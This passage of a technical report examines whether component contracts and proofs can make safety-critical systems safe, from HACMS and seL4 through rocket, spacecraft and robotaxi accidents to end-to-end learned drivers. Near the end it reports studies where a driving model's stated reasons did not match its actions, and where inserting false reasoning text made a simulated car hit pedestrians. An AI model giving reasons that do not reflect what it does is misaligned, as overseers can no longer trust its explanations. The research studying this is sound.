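Fisher and colleagues give an example of bugs in parts of a system that a proof doesn't cover. Testers who ran C compilers on random programs found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. CompCert's bugs were all in an unverified part of the compiler or in the model of the hardware. The testers found no errors in the verified part after about six years of processor time.

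### Faults that appeared when the parts met

The proofs also didn't prevent faults in how the engineers joined the parts. Rockwell Collins reports that such faults took several months and several person-months of work to fix.

The worst delays came from drivers, the programs that operate hardware devices. On the quadcopter, one driver failed to clear an interrupt, a signal that a device needs attention. The interrupt kept recurring, which delayed other tasks and eventually made the quadcopter fail. The fault appeared only when the full software was running, and the team fixed it two weeks before a demonstration. Another driver made the clock run 33% too slowly. A component that measures time with a slow clock can exceed a 200 ms limit in its contract without detecting it.

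Other faults came from disagreements between tools. Three tools generated code that handled time, and they initially used different units and starting values. In another case, Ivory's code treated a block of memory as 300 bytes long, but a file generated by another tool made it only 67 bytes long. When the Ivory code cleared the block, it erased more than 200 bytes of other data and crashed the program. Ivory is designed to prevent this kind of memory error, but its guarantee depended on every file describing the data in the same way, which the tools did not check.

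### What changes when a component is learned

The HACMS researchers left the perception software unverified. The quadcopter's camera program looked for objects of a chosen colour, and they used it as an example of untrusted code. In an April 2017 demonstration, an attacker crashed the Linux partition that contained it. The quadcopter continued to respond to the ground station, and the operator restarted the partition within seconds. A self-driving car can't isolate its perception network in the same way, because it needs the network's output to steer and brake.

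The attack through the helicopter's camera software shows this limit more clearly. In one of its flight modes, the helicopter circles the point its camera is aimed at. The altered software reported a false point outside the permitted area. The kernel allowed this report because the camera software had permission to send it. A separate monitor stopped the attack by comparing the helicopter's position and velocity with a fixed rectangle on a map. If the false point had been inside the rectangle, the monitor would not have intervened.

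A car could use a similar monitor to stay on a mapped road, but the map doesn't show where pedestrians are. If a perception network misses a pedestrian, the planner receives a wrong message from an authorised sender. The kernel can guarantee that no other component altered the message, but not that the message is correct.

Assured Autonomy addressed this harder case. One of its test problems was Boeing's taxiing aircraft, the one that uses TaxiNet's estimates to steer. The study by Păsăreanu and colleagues, described earlier, differs from HACMS in where its contracts came from and in who had to discharge them:

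| | HACMS aircraft | TaxiNet study |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the contracts | The command protocol and Boeing's requirements | A program derived them from the controller and a model of the aircraft |
| Proof | The kernel separates components, and the modelled design handles commands correctly | The modelled aircraft is safe if the estimates satisfy the assumption |
| Tests | Flights and attacks by the Red Team | The network's error rates on sample images |
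| Monitor | The helicopter's position relative to a boundary | The network's estimates |
| Who discharges the component contracts | Developers, through language rules, model checking or testing | Nobody for every image, so a monitor checks the estimates |
| Main untested or unproved assumptions | Correct hardware, drivers and message conversion | The aircraft moves exactly as modelled, and new images resemble the old ones |

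HACMS engineers had a written protocol that specified what a correct message handler does. The TaxiNet researchers had no such document for the images, so they derived a requirement from the controller. The resulting contract was precise, but the network often violated it, and neither the monitor nor the proof could make the network more accurate. The monitors on Ruchkin and colleagues' simulated underwater vehicle were similarly limited, since they could only estimate how likely the proof's assumptions were to hold.

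### What came after

DARPA followed HACMS with a programme called Cyber Assured Systems Engineering. In *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering*, Cofer (2022) describes its aim as making the earlier approach repeatable, scalable and more incremental. Engineers import security requirements, change the design to meet them, generate some components from formal specifications, and check the design with AGREE. Cofer illustrates the resulting tools, called BriefCASE, with the design of a surveillance drone. When an engineer changes the design, the tools automatically update the associated evidence. Otherwise, the proofs could describe an older version of the system.

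Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* reports that the success of HACMS also led to a clause in a US defence law directing the Department of Defense to study its methods. By September 2025, the approach had reached product development at Collins Aerospace. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) presents the company's work on small unmanned aircraft, whose mission computers handle data at several levels of secrecy. A related open platform combines seL4 with several Linux-style partitions, components written in Rust, and a system model with formal properties. As in HACMS, the guarantees concern how components communicate, not whether a camera has identified an object correctly.

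Cars could use such guarantees too. In 2015, two researchers remotely disabled the transmission of a Jeep on a highway by breaking into the unit that connects the car to the mobile network. Fisher and colleagues report that this led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles. A kernel that isolates that unit from the transmission controller could block this route, as long as no permitted message can carry the attack. Klein and colleagues state that this approach requires the design of the connections to be enough, by itself, to enforce the desired property. The connections can ensure that the entertainment system cannot command the brakes, but braking for every pedestrian also depends on what the perception network recognises.

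As of October 2026, no company appears to have published a contract-based proof of the complete driving software it runs on public roads. The closest published work on driving software, by Goyal and colleagues and by Vin and colleagues, uses simulation. Companies may have stronger confidential evidence, but outside engineers can't check which assumptions it depends on or whether anyone has discharged them.

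## Can a system fail when every component meets its specification?

The faults that HACMS engineers found when they joined their components cost months of work but hurt nobody. Similar mismatches have destroyed a rocket and a spacecraft, and one contributed to a death on a public road. The Patriot battery at Dhahran also failed this way, because its operators ran it for longer than its designers had assumed. The official record of five other failures shows who promised what and who relied on it. The mismatches are of four kinds:

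- Guarantee broken: a component didn't deliver what its specification required, although its assumptions held.
- Assumption false: engineers had stated a condition that the design relied on, and it didn't hold.
- Assumption never written: a component needed a condition that its specification left out.
- System requirement missing: nobody had required the behaviour that would have prevented the harm, so every component could meet its contract and the accident could still happen.

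Only a broken guarantee means that a component missed its specification.

### Ariane 501: a limit missing from the specification

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after its engine ignition sequence began, then broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Engineers had reused this system from Ariane 4 with practically the same software.

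Part of that software aligned the unit before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that Ariane 4 crews could quickly restart a countdown stopped in its last seconds. While it ran, the software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion failed.

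The specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down one cycle earlier, a common-cause failure. The active unit then sent diagnostic data. The main computer interpreted this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened.

The supplier had built the unit to its specification. The missing condition was that the number must fit into 16 bits. Engineers had considered this risk, but to keep the computer's workload below 80%, they protected only the conversions they thought needed it. They found seven variables at risk, protected four, and left three unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a large margin kept them in range. The project partners agreed to this, but the source code gave no reason for it, and the Board concluded that the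 volume of documentation had in effect hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

A contract would have exposed the problem if it had included both the assumption that the number is at most 32,767 and the rocket's trajectory. Ariane 5's trajectory violates that assumption, although Ariane 4's satisfies it. The Board recommended a similar check for all flight software, in which every implicit assumption about the values a program receives is identified and compared with the restrictions on the equipment.

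The Board's criticism of the testing also applies to component proofs. Engineers simulated complete flights many times, but used a software model instead of the real units, partly because they considered the units fully qualified on their own. The Board saw a "definite risk" in relying on that qualification or on earlier use in Ariane 4. It found that including the units in the simulation could have revealed the failure.

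### Mars Climate Orbiter: the wrong units in a correct interface

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, in December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999 as it was entering orbit around Mars. During the journey, its thrusters fired from time to time to slow the flywheels that controlled its orientation. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, so the navigators needed to know the firing's impulse, which is force multiplied by time.

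According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), a ground program recorded the impulse of each thruster firing in pound-seconds, although the interface specification required newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor. The spacecraft's asymmetrical solar array also made the firings 10 to 14 times as frequent as the navigators expected. The navigators had aimed to pass 226 km above Mars, but investigators later estimated that the spacecraft came within 57 km. It needed an altitude of at least 80 km to survive.

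In this case the contract was right, but the ground program violated it. The program's developers had promised newton-seconds, and the navigators assumed newton-seconds, so a tool that checked whether the two contracts were compatible would have found no error. According to NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), neither the programmers nor the testers used the interface specification properly, and investigators found no evidence of complete end-to-end testing. A formal proof of the program could also miss such an error unless the contract specifies the unit and the proof tracks it, because "impulse equals force times time" is true in both systems of units.

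Comparing the figures with a second source, as the run-time monitors described earlier do, might have exposed the error. The spacecraft calculated its own velocity changes in the correct units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators learned this only long after launch. Within a week of starting to use the ground program's files in April 1999, they noticed that the figures were too low, but their tracking measured speed only along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. They discussed the discrepancy by email instead of filing a formal report, and nobody resolved it.

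### Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a modified Volvo with an Uber employee in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 20 m/s, the speed in the braking example.

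| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
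| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The mismatch was between classification and prediction. Whenever an object's classification changed, the prediction software discarded its earlier positions. The software predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow that lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. Its predictions were therefore usable only if an object kept the same label for several readings, which the classifier did not ensure. The pedestrian's successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road.

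The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second in an emergency, because false alarms could cause needless violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software was to check the hazard or the operator was to take over. After that, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision without exceeding its braking limit of 7 m/s². It couldn't, because the car needed about 27 m to stop from 43 mph (19 m/s) at that rate and had been only about 22 m away when the emergency began. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

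As a contract, the braking rule assumes that the maximum permitted braking can prevent the collision, and guarantees that the car will then brake. In the worst cases that assumption was false, so the rule required nothing. Braking hard would still have lowered the impact speed, but Uber had not required braking for that purpose. Uber also had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks, although its test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators reported occasionally meeting such pedestrians.

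The design also assumed an attentive operator, and Uber had written this assumption into its procedures. It was false that night. A video was streaming on the operator's phone for the whole trip, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Supervisors could have checked the assumption with the camera that faced the driver's seat, but they told investigators that they rarely reviewed its recordings.

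Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Uber's replacement did not refine Volvo's system, since Volvo's also braked to reduce the severity of a crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its own system active and perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

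### San Francisco: a safe manoeuvre with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her beneath it, dragging her about 6 m. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. According to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*, Exponent found that the taxi failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* adds that the software classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

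The collision classifier thus broke its guarantee. Pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car, and even a correct "side impact" classification would not have established that, because a person hit by the side of a car can also fall beneath it. Pulling over to reach a safe state is a fallback, like those that take over when a run-time monitor raises an alarm, and a fallback needs its own contract.

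In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, writes that the taxi's software lost track of a pedestrian after another car hit her, and that her legs were partly in view of one of the taxi's cameras while it dragged her. He argues that waiting for confirmation from a remote operator would have prevented the dragging, and he believes the taxi had several ways to avoid hitting her. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. Exponent's analysis was part of a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose clients include both Cruise and GM, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out.

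### Phoenix: a pole that the car could see

In a milder case in May 2024, an empty Waymo taxi hit a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. Nobody was hurt. The following month Waymo filed a recall of 672 vehicles with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. It explained that its software had given the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of how harmful it would be to hit an object. The car's map also didn't mark the edge of the driveable surface there, and the pole stood level with the alley, without a kerb in front of it.

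A contract requiring perception to detect every pole would not have prevented this collision. The planner needed either a correct damage score or a complete map, but the software did not produce a correct score and the map was incomplete at the same spot. Waymo corrected both the score and the map.

### Which of these could contracts have caught?

| Failure | Condition that did not hold | Kind | Could a contract check have found it? |
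|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | The number fits into 16 bits | Assumption never written | Yes, once the specification included the limit and the trajectory |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Impulses are in newton-seconds | Guarantee broken | Not by comparing contracts, only by testing or proving the program |
| Tempe | The operator is watching the road | Assumption false | No, but a monitor could have |
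| Tempe | Objects keep their labels long enough to track | Assumption never written | Yes, once someone had written it |
| Tempe | The car expects people away from crosswalks and brakes to soften a crash | System requirement missing | No |
| San Francisco | The collision has the right label | Guarantee broken | Not by comparing contracts, only by testing the classifier |
| San Francisco | The car stays still until it is clear that nobody is beneath it | System requirement missing | No |
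| Phoenix | The damage score reflects the harm | Guarantee broken | Not by comparing contracts, only by testing the scores |
| Phoenix | The map marks every edge | Assumption false | No, but a survey of the alley could have |

Some of these labels depend on documents that are not public. If Cruise had a written rule about people under the car, for example, that failure would belong in a different row.

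Comparing written contracts can show that one component's guarantee doesn't satisfy another's assumption, but not that a program breaks its guarantee or that an operator has stopped paying attention. It is least useful when a requirement is missing, because a proof covers only the requirements it starts from.

### Leveson's argument: start from the whole system

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson has argued for decades, including in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), that older methods of hazard analysis focus too narrowly on component failures. Fault tree analysis works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from each component and traces the effects of its failure. Neither is well suited to accidents in which no component fails.

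One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The most likely cause was that the landing legs briefly triggered the touchdown sensors as they unfolded, and the software shut down the engines while the craft was still about 40 m above the ground. Engineers knew the sensors could give such a signal, but the software had no requirement to ignore it, so both the sensors and the software behaved as specified.

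Leveson concludes that reliability and safety are different properties. A reliable component meets its specification, while safety depends on how the components, the operators and the surroundings interact. It therefore makes no sense to call a component safe without saying which system it is in. For example, the inertial reference system whose failure led to the loss of Ariane 5 had flown on Ariane 4 without this failure.

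Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Every controller, whether a program, a driver or a manager, gives commands, receives feedback, and acts on a model of the process it controls. Accidents happen when commands don't keep the system within its safety limits, often because a controller's model no longer matches reality. In San Francisco, the taxi's model didn't include the person under the car. The same analysis applies to Uber's supervisors in Tempe, who had a camera as feedback but rarely used it. Contracts between software components don't cover this kind of human supervision.

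### An STPA step on the braking example

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method of hazard analysis based on this model. Leveson and John Thomas describe four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018):

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, with its commands and feedback.
3. Look for ways in which each command could be unsafe.
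4. Find out why a controller might give such a command, or why the system might not carry out a safe one.

In the braking example, the loss is an injury in a collision. One hazard is that the car gets too close to an obstacle to stop, and another is that it slows too suddenly for the traffic behind. The planner controls the brakes and receives distance estimates as feedback. In the third step, the analyst checks the command "full braking" in four ways:

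| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The planner doesn't brake for an obstacle 40 m ahead |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The planner brakes fully with another car close behind |
| Too early or too late | The planner first brakes when the obstacle is 43 m away |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The planner releases the brakes while the car is still moving toward the obstacle |

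The braking proof already covers missing and late commands, but it doesn't cover a car behind. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 20 m, and the driver behind takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², as hard as the front car. By the time that driver brakes, the gap has shrunk to about 13 m and the cars are closing at 9 m/s. The second car hits the first about 1.5 s later, even though all three contracts hold and the front car stops short of the obstacle, as proved. A planner that always braked fully would also satisfy its contract, because the contract requires braking in some situations but never forbids it.

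For the command that stops too soon, the fourth step is to ask why the planner might release the brakes. The obstacle might be too close to the bumper for the camera to see, or a tracker might drop it after its label changes, as in Tempe. The perception contract rules out both, but the planner has no protection if the network violates that contract. A safer requirement is that the planner holds full braking, once it has begun, until the car stops. As the San Francisco case shows, the car should also stay stopped until something other than the camera estimate confirms that the way is clear.

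### What defenders of contracts answer

Much of Leveson's criticism targets specifications that describe a component in isolation. A contract also records what the component needs from its surroundings, so it partly describes interaction. The Ariane unit met a specification that had no velocity limit. A contract with that limit would have ruled out using the unit on Ariane 5, without implying that it was safe in general.

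Engineers can also derive contracts from system hazards, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft, or from the results of an STPA. The planner's contract would get a second clause, to brake fully only when the estimate is 50 m or less, and the perception contract would limit false obstacles. The hazard from behind would add an assumption that the following car keeps at least 30 m away, the distance it covers in 1.5 s. The car in front can measure this gap but can't enforce it, so its planner needs a rule for when the gap is shorter, such as driving more slowly.

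John Rushby accepts Leveson's diagnosis in *Composing Safe Systems*, which starts from the observation that component-based systems generally fail through unintended or incorrect interactions. He proposes removing the unintended interactions through partitioning, of the kind the seL4 kernel provided in HACMS, and then verifying the intended ones.

In an earlier report, *Modular Certification*, Rushby asks when safety arguments for separate aircraft components can be combined, given that regulators certify an aircraft as a whole. He argues that ordinary assume-guarantee reasoning isn't enough because it describes only working components. Each component also needs abnormal assumptions and guarantees, which describe what it may face when a neighbour fails and what it will still deliver. Engineers have to show that each component performs its own function safely, that its guarantees are true,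 and that one component's failure can't set off a chain of worse ones.

Ariane 501 had no abnormal contract. When the reference unit failed, it put diagnostic data where the main computer expected flight data. The unit's specification described its behaviour after an error, but its designers had considered only random hardware faults, for which a second, identical unit is a reasonable remedy. With an abnormal contract, the main computer's designers would have had to specify what the computer should do if both units stopped.

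Rushby's conditions are easier to meet inside a computer than on a road, because a kernel cannot prevent fog from degrading two sensors or the car's speed from blurring its camera images. Engineers have to find these physical interactions and write them into contracts.

### Does STPA find more than the older methods?

Leveson reports that systems do fail this way. Her strongest example is a comparison sponsored by the Electric Power Research Institute, which is funded by the US power industry. Analysts applied several methods to the same nuclear plant system, and by her account, only STPA revealed a scenario that had already happened at a real plant without the analysts knowing. This is better evidence than a count of hazards, because the incident shows that the scenario was possible. But the comparison covers only one system and one incident, and a skilled analyst may find more than a novice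 with any method.

Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues got a less favourable result in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (2019). They applied both methods to a forward collision avoidance system, which is close to the braking example, and found the two gave similar results. They also studied only one system, and they had done the STPA in an earlier study, so what they learned then may have helped them with the FMEA.

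Neither study measured accidents, and a longer list of hazards is valuable only if engineers act on the extra ones. Neither comparison shows how many dangerous scenarios both methods missed.

### Can the assumptions be known before integration?

Both sides agree that interactions between components cause accidents and that someone has to write down the conditions that prevent them. They disagree about whether and how engineers can find those conditions before joining the components.

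Rushby proposes assumption synthesis, in which engineers model-check a very abstract design before building its components. Each counterexample shows them an interaction that breaks the requirement, and they either change the design or add an assumption that rules it out. This finds only interactions that the model includes, so a model of Ariane's flight control without the alignment software could not have shown the overflow. Leveson's method works from hazards and needs no formal model, so it can include operators and managers. But it depends on what the analysts think of, and it can't show that they have thought of everything.

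The accidents give each side some support. Ariane's engineers had identified the variable that overflowed, and Uber's operators had met pedestrians away from crosswalks, so in both cases someone knew the relevant fact beforehand. Other conditions are harder to foresee. An engineer could easily have required that a taxi never move with a person beneath it, but would have been less likely to list the sequence in which another car throws a pedestrian under it and the software then misjudges her position.

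Judging by accidents favours the optimists, because almost any assumption looks obvious once an investigator has named it. In a fairer test, a team would record its assumptions before integration, then check whether each fault it finds afterwards violates one of them. HACMS is weak evidence that the results would be discouraging. Its engineers had formal contracts for the components they modelled, but integration still exposed the driver and memory faults described earlier.

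## Is there anything to write contracts about in an end-to-end learned driver?

All three contracts in the braking example rely on the distance estimate that perception passes to the planner. Some newer driving systems never produce that estimate, and others produce it but have planners that don't depend on it. Engineers call these systems end-to-end because they are trained as a whole, from camera images to a trajectory (the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds).

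### Four ways to build the driver

| Design | Example | What the planner works from | What a perception contract could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | Autoware | A list of objects with positions and speeds | The error in each entry |
| Jointly trained modules | UniAD | Internal signals, from which the network also decodes an object list | The list, which the planner may not use |
| Single network | DrivoR | Internal signals only | Nothing |
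| Vision-language-action model | Alpamayo | Internal signals and a written reason | Whether the reason is true |

UniAD won the best paper award at CVPR 2023, a major computer vision conference. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), its perception and prediction parts exchange queries, lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns during training. Engineers train all the parts toward a good final plan. *ProDrive* (2026) credits this with reducing the errors that build up when separate modules run in sequence.

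Other developers drop the object labels and train on trajectories, sometimes with scores for each one. *GGDriver* (2026) reports that on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, a planner of this kind matches or exceeds planners with extensive perception training.

A vision-language-action model also outputs text. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, an open model with ten billion parameters, generates a short reason for its action, such as slowing down because the light is red, then a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds.

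The basic rule still applies to a single network, but there is little left to divide. M2 is the camera and the network, M1 is the controller that follows the trajectory, and A becomes "every trajectory is safe to follow". Proving that M2 satisfies A is nearly as hard as proving the whole car safe. Retraining the network also means gathering new evidence about the whole car, not just one component.

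### Why a readable object list does not restore the contract

Joint training seems to avoid this problem, since engineers can still decode an object list and measure its accuracy. But the planner uses the queries directly. Write q for the queries, D for the part that decodes the list and P for the planner:

> separate modules: list = D(q), plan = P(list)
> joint training: list = D(q), plan = P(q)

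When perception and planning are separate modules, two scenes that produce the same object list produce the same plan, so a correct list limits what the car can do. Joint training can remove this limit because the same list can accompany different plans. For example, the list may correctly show an obstacle 45 m ahead while the plan keeps the car at 20 m/s.

An engineer could state the missing link between D and P as a contract: whenever D(q) shows an obstacle within 50 m, P(q) brakes. Unlike "detect every pedestrian", this is a precise formula. But someone would have to prove it for both networks together, over every q that a camera image could produce.

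*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured which objects influence SparseDrive, a planner with readable object outputs. It removed the query for one detected object at a time and recorded how far the plan moved. The paper then compared this with a physical estimate of whether the object could matter, based on the object's type, the time to a collision and whether it was in the car's path. Relevant objects had 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones, but in some frames the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan as far as a relevant one did. The physical estimate came from SparseDrive's own detections, so the audit could not include objects that the network had missed.

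*Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a planner drives better when it receives readable facts about the scene. A vision-language model described each scene, including the traffic light, the vehicle ahead and the free distance. The researchers left an existing planner, Drive-JEPA, unchanged. They trained components that took the facts as input, and they also wrote an explicit check that removed any path contradicting a fact. They scored the driving out of 100 on a set of difficult scenes.

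| Use of the facts | Score with facts | Score without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Input to a learned component that ranks paths | 35.5 | 36.7 |
| Input to a retrained part of the planner | 39.4 | 40.8 |
| Explicit check | 43.6 | 41.2 |
| Explicit check with exact facts from maps and labels | 45.6 | 41.2 |

Removing the facts changed the ranking component's choice in more than a third of frames. Yet its chosen path agreed with all the stated facts in only about half of the frames. Both learned components were weak, scoring below the original planner even without facts, and a better design might use the facts well. The benefit of the explicit check is also uncertain. Compared with changing the same frames without consulting any facts, the check's advantage fell to 2.0 points, with a margin of error that included zero. With exact facts, the advantage was 3.6 points and clearly above zero.

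### Does a written reason constrain the trajectory?

A written reason looks like a specification that the car produces as it drives. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 reasons from Alpamayo 1.5 against the trajectories that followed. Fifty reasons were unreliable, mostly because they described something that the images didn't support. Of the other 100, 26 came with a trajectory that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre, so only 74 of the 150 cases had both a reliable reason and a trajectory that followed it. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe everyday driving.

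Inconsistency was a useful warning, since seven of the 26 inconsistent trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 consistent ones. Yu and colleagues' best automatic monitor flagged most of the unsafe inconsistent cases but also raised many false alarms.

Even when the text and the trajectory agree, the text may not have caused the trajectory. In *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Uber tested this in simulation by replacing the written reasons. For the model ORION, the stated intention matched the action in 74% to 100% of cases. Inserting a reason that had previously accompanied braking shortened the planned distance over three seconds by 0.44 m on average. Inserting the same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 m, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 m. ORION's trajectory therefore responded to the text, but apparently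 not to its meaning.

Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the inserted text. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a false reason about a car ahead while the road was empty, the vehicle travelled 20 m less in 5.9 seconds. They then put obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text saying that it was clear. The vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, although it had always stopped without the false text. It still stopped for a parked car blocking the lane. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the simulator's images differ from Alpamayo's training data, which probably exaggerates the effect of the text.

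An engineer can rely on a model's stated reason only if it controls the trajectory, but then errors in the reason can also affect the driving. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues that agreement between reasoning and action is necessary but not sufficient for the reasoning to be faithful.

### Why companies choose these designs

Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end design. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, who said the modular version was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". For instance, a planner has to weigh a jolt from a pothole against moving into the next lane, a trade-off that is hard to write as a rule. Wayve, a British company, trains a single network for the whole task and argues that it adapts more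 easily to new cities and driving conditions. These statements do not address whether separate software checks the network's output.

Nvidia argues that written reasoning helps in rare situations, which developers call the long tail. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper on an earlier version of the model, reports open-loop and closed-loop tests.

*Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned signals and are trained together. The model also outputs objects and road features in a structured form, which Waymo uses to validate the driving in real time. In a blog post, Waymo (2026) argues that a pure end-to-end network risks failures that nobody can explain, and calls its separate onboard validation layer "non-negotiable" for driving without a human. That layer is itself an AI system, and it monitors every trajectory the driver proposes.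 Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with companies that use single networks.

In a 2017 paper, Mobileye argued for explicit rules and proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal limits on how a car may move near other road users. The rules don't depend on how the planner works, so they can also constrain a learned one. Mobileye's separate camera and radar-lidar subsystems, described earlier, address the different problem of locating those road users.

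### Which design drives better?

An open-loop test compares a planned trajectory with what a human driver did, but the car never follows the plan. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car as planned, so errors in the plan affect what happens next. According to the 2024 survey, UniAD had been validated only in open loop. Guo and colleagues found that removing the influence of irrelevant objects changed SparseDrive's open-loop errors by less than 0.1 m, so open-loop scores can't show which objects a planner depends on.

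Closed-loop scores can mislead too. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models on recorded drives, using camera images, the car's speed and past positions, and its route. A model trained without images scored 92.5 out of 100 in a three-second closed-loop test, and one trained with images and written reasoning scored 92.4. Without the speed, past positions and route, the second model's score fell to 79.2. Over three seconds, a model can apparently do well by continuing the car's present motion. Other road users in the test also didn't react to the car.

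With perfect knowledge of the surroundings, hand-written rules can still do better than a learned planner. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports 16-second closed-loop tests in which the rule-based PDM-Closed, given the true objects, succeeded in 89.7% of cases and the learned Diffusion Planner in 56.8%. On the difficult NAVSIM scenes, Jain and colleagues list 56.6 points for PDM-Closed, again given the true objects, and 56.3 for the best published camera-only planner.

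These results don't settle whether a readable interface reduces performance, since no real car receives a perfect object list. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, according to Axios, but that record doesn't isolate the effect of its architecture from the effects of its sensors, maps and testing.

### What contracts can still cover

The trajectory has a clear meaning, so an engineer can write a contract about it. Suppose a checker with its own distance sensor replaces the network's trajectory with full braking whenever the sensor reads 50 m or less at 20 m/s. If the sensor takes ten readings a second, each within 3 m of the true distance, the calculation in the braking example applies unchanged, and the car stops with 1.7 m to spare. At 10 m/s, the same calculation gives a braking threshold of about 17 m. In the basic rule, M1 is now the checker, the brakes and the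 car, and M2 is the checker's sensor. The network is no longer part of the proof, but the checker must finish within the 83 ms of delay that the stopping margin allows.

This moves the perception problem to the checker, where it is easier. The checker only has to find obstacles in the car's path, not work out what a pedestrian intends to do, and it can use a sensor with a published specification. But if the checker uses the driving network's cameras or training data, both may miss the same obstacle. If the checker is a neural network, as part of Waymo's may be, its accuracy needs the same kind of statistical evidence as any other perception network's.

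Jain and colleagues' explicit check depends heavily on this accuracy. Its vision-language model missed about a third of red lights in real images, and a missed light leaves the dangerous path in place. The simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40% of the 1,221 frames that the check changed in the difficult scenes. In a later version of their system, a limit on how far the car could go raised the score by 3.7 points on the 344 ordinary test scenes where the original planner failed, but lowered it by 2.1 points on the rest because it sometimes stopped the car unnecessarily.

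Two other kinds of contract leave perception inside the network:

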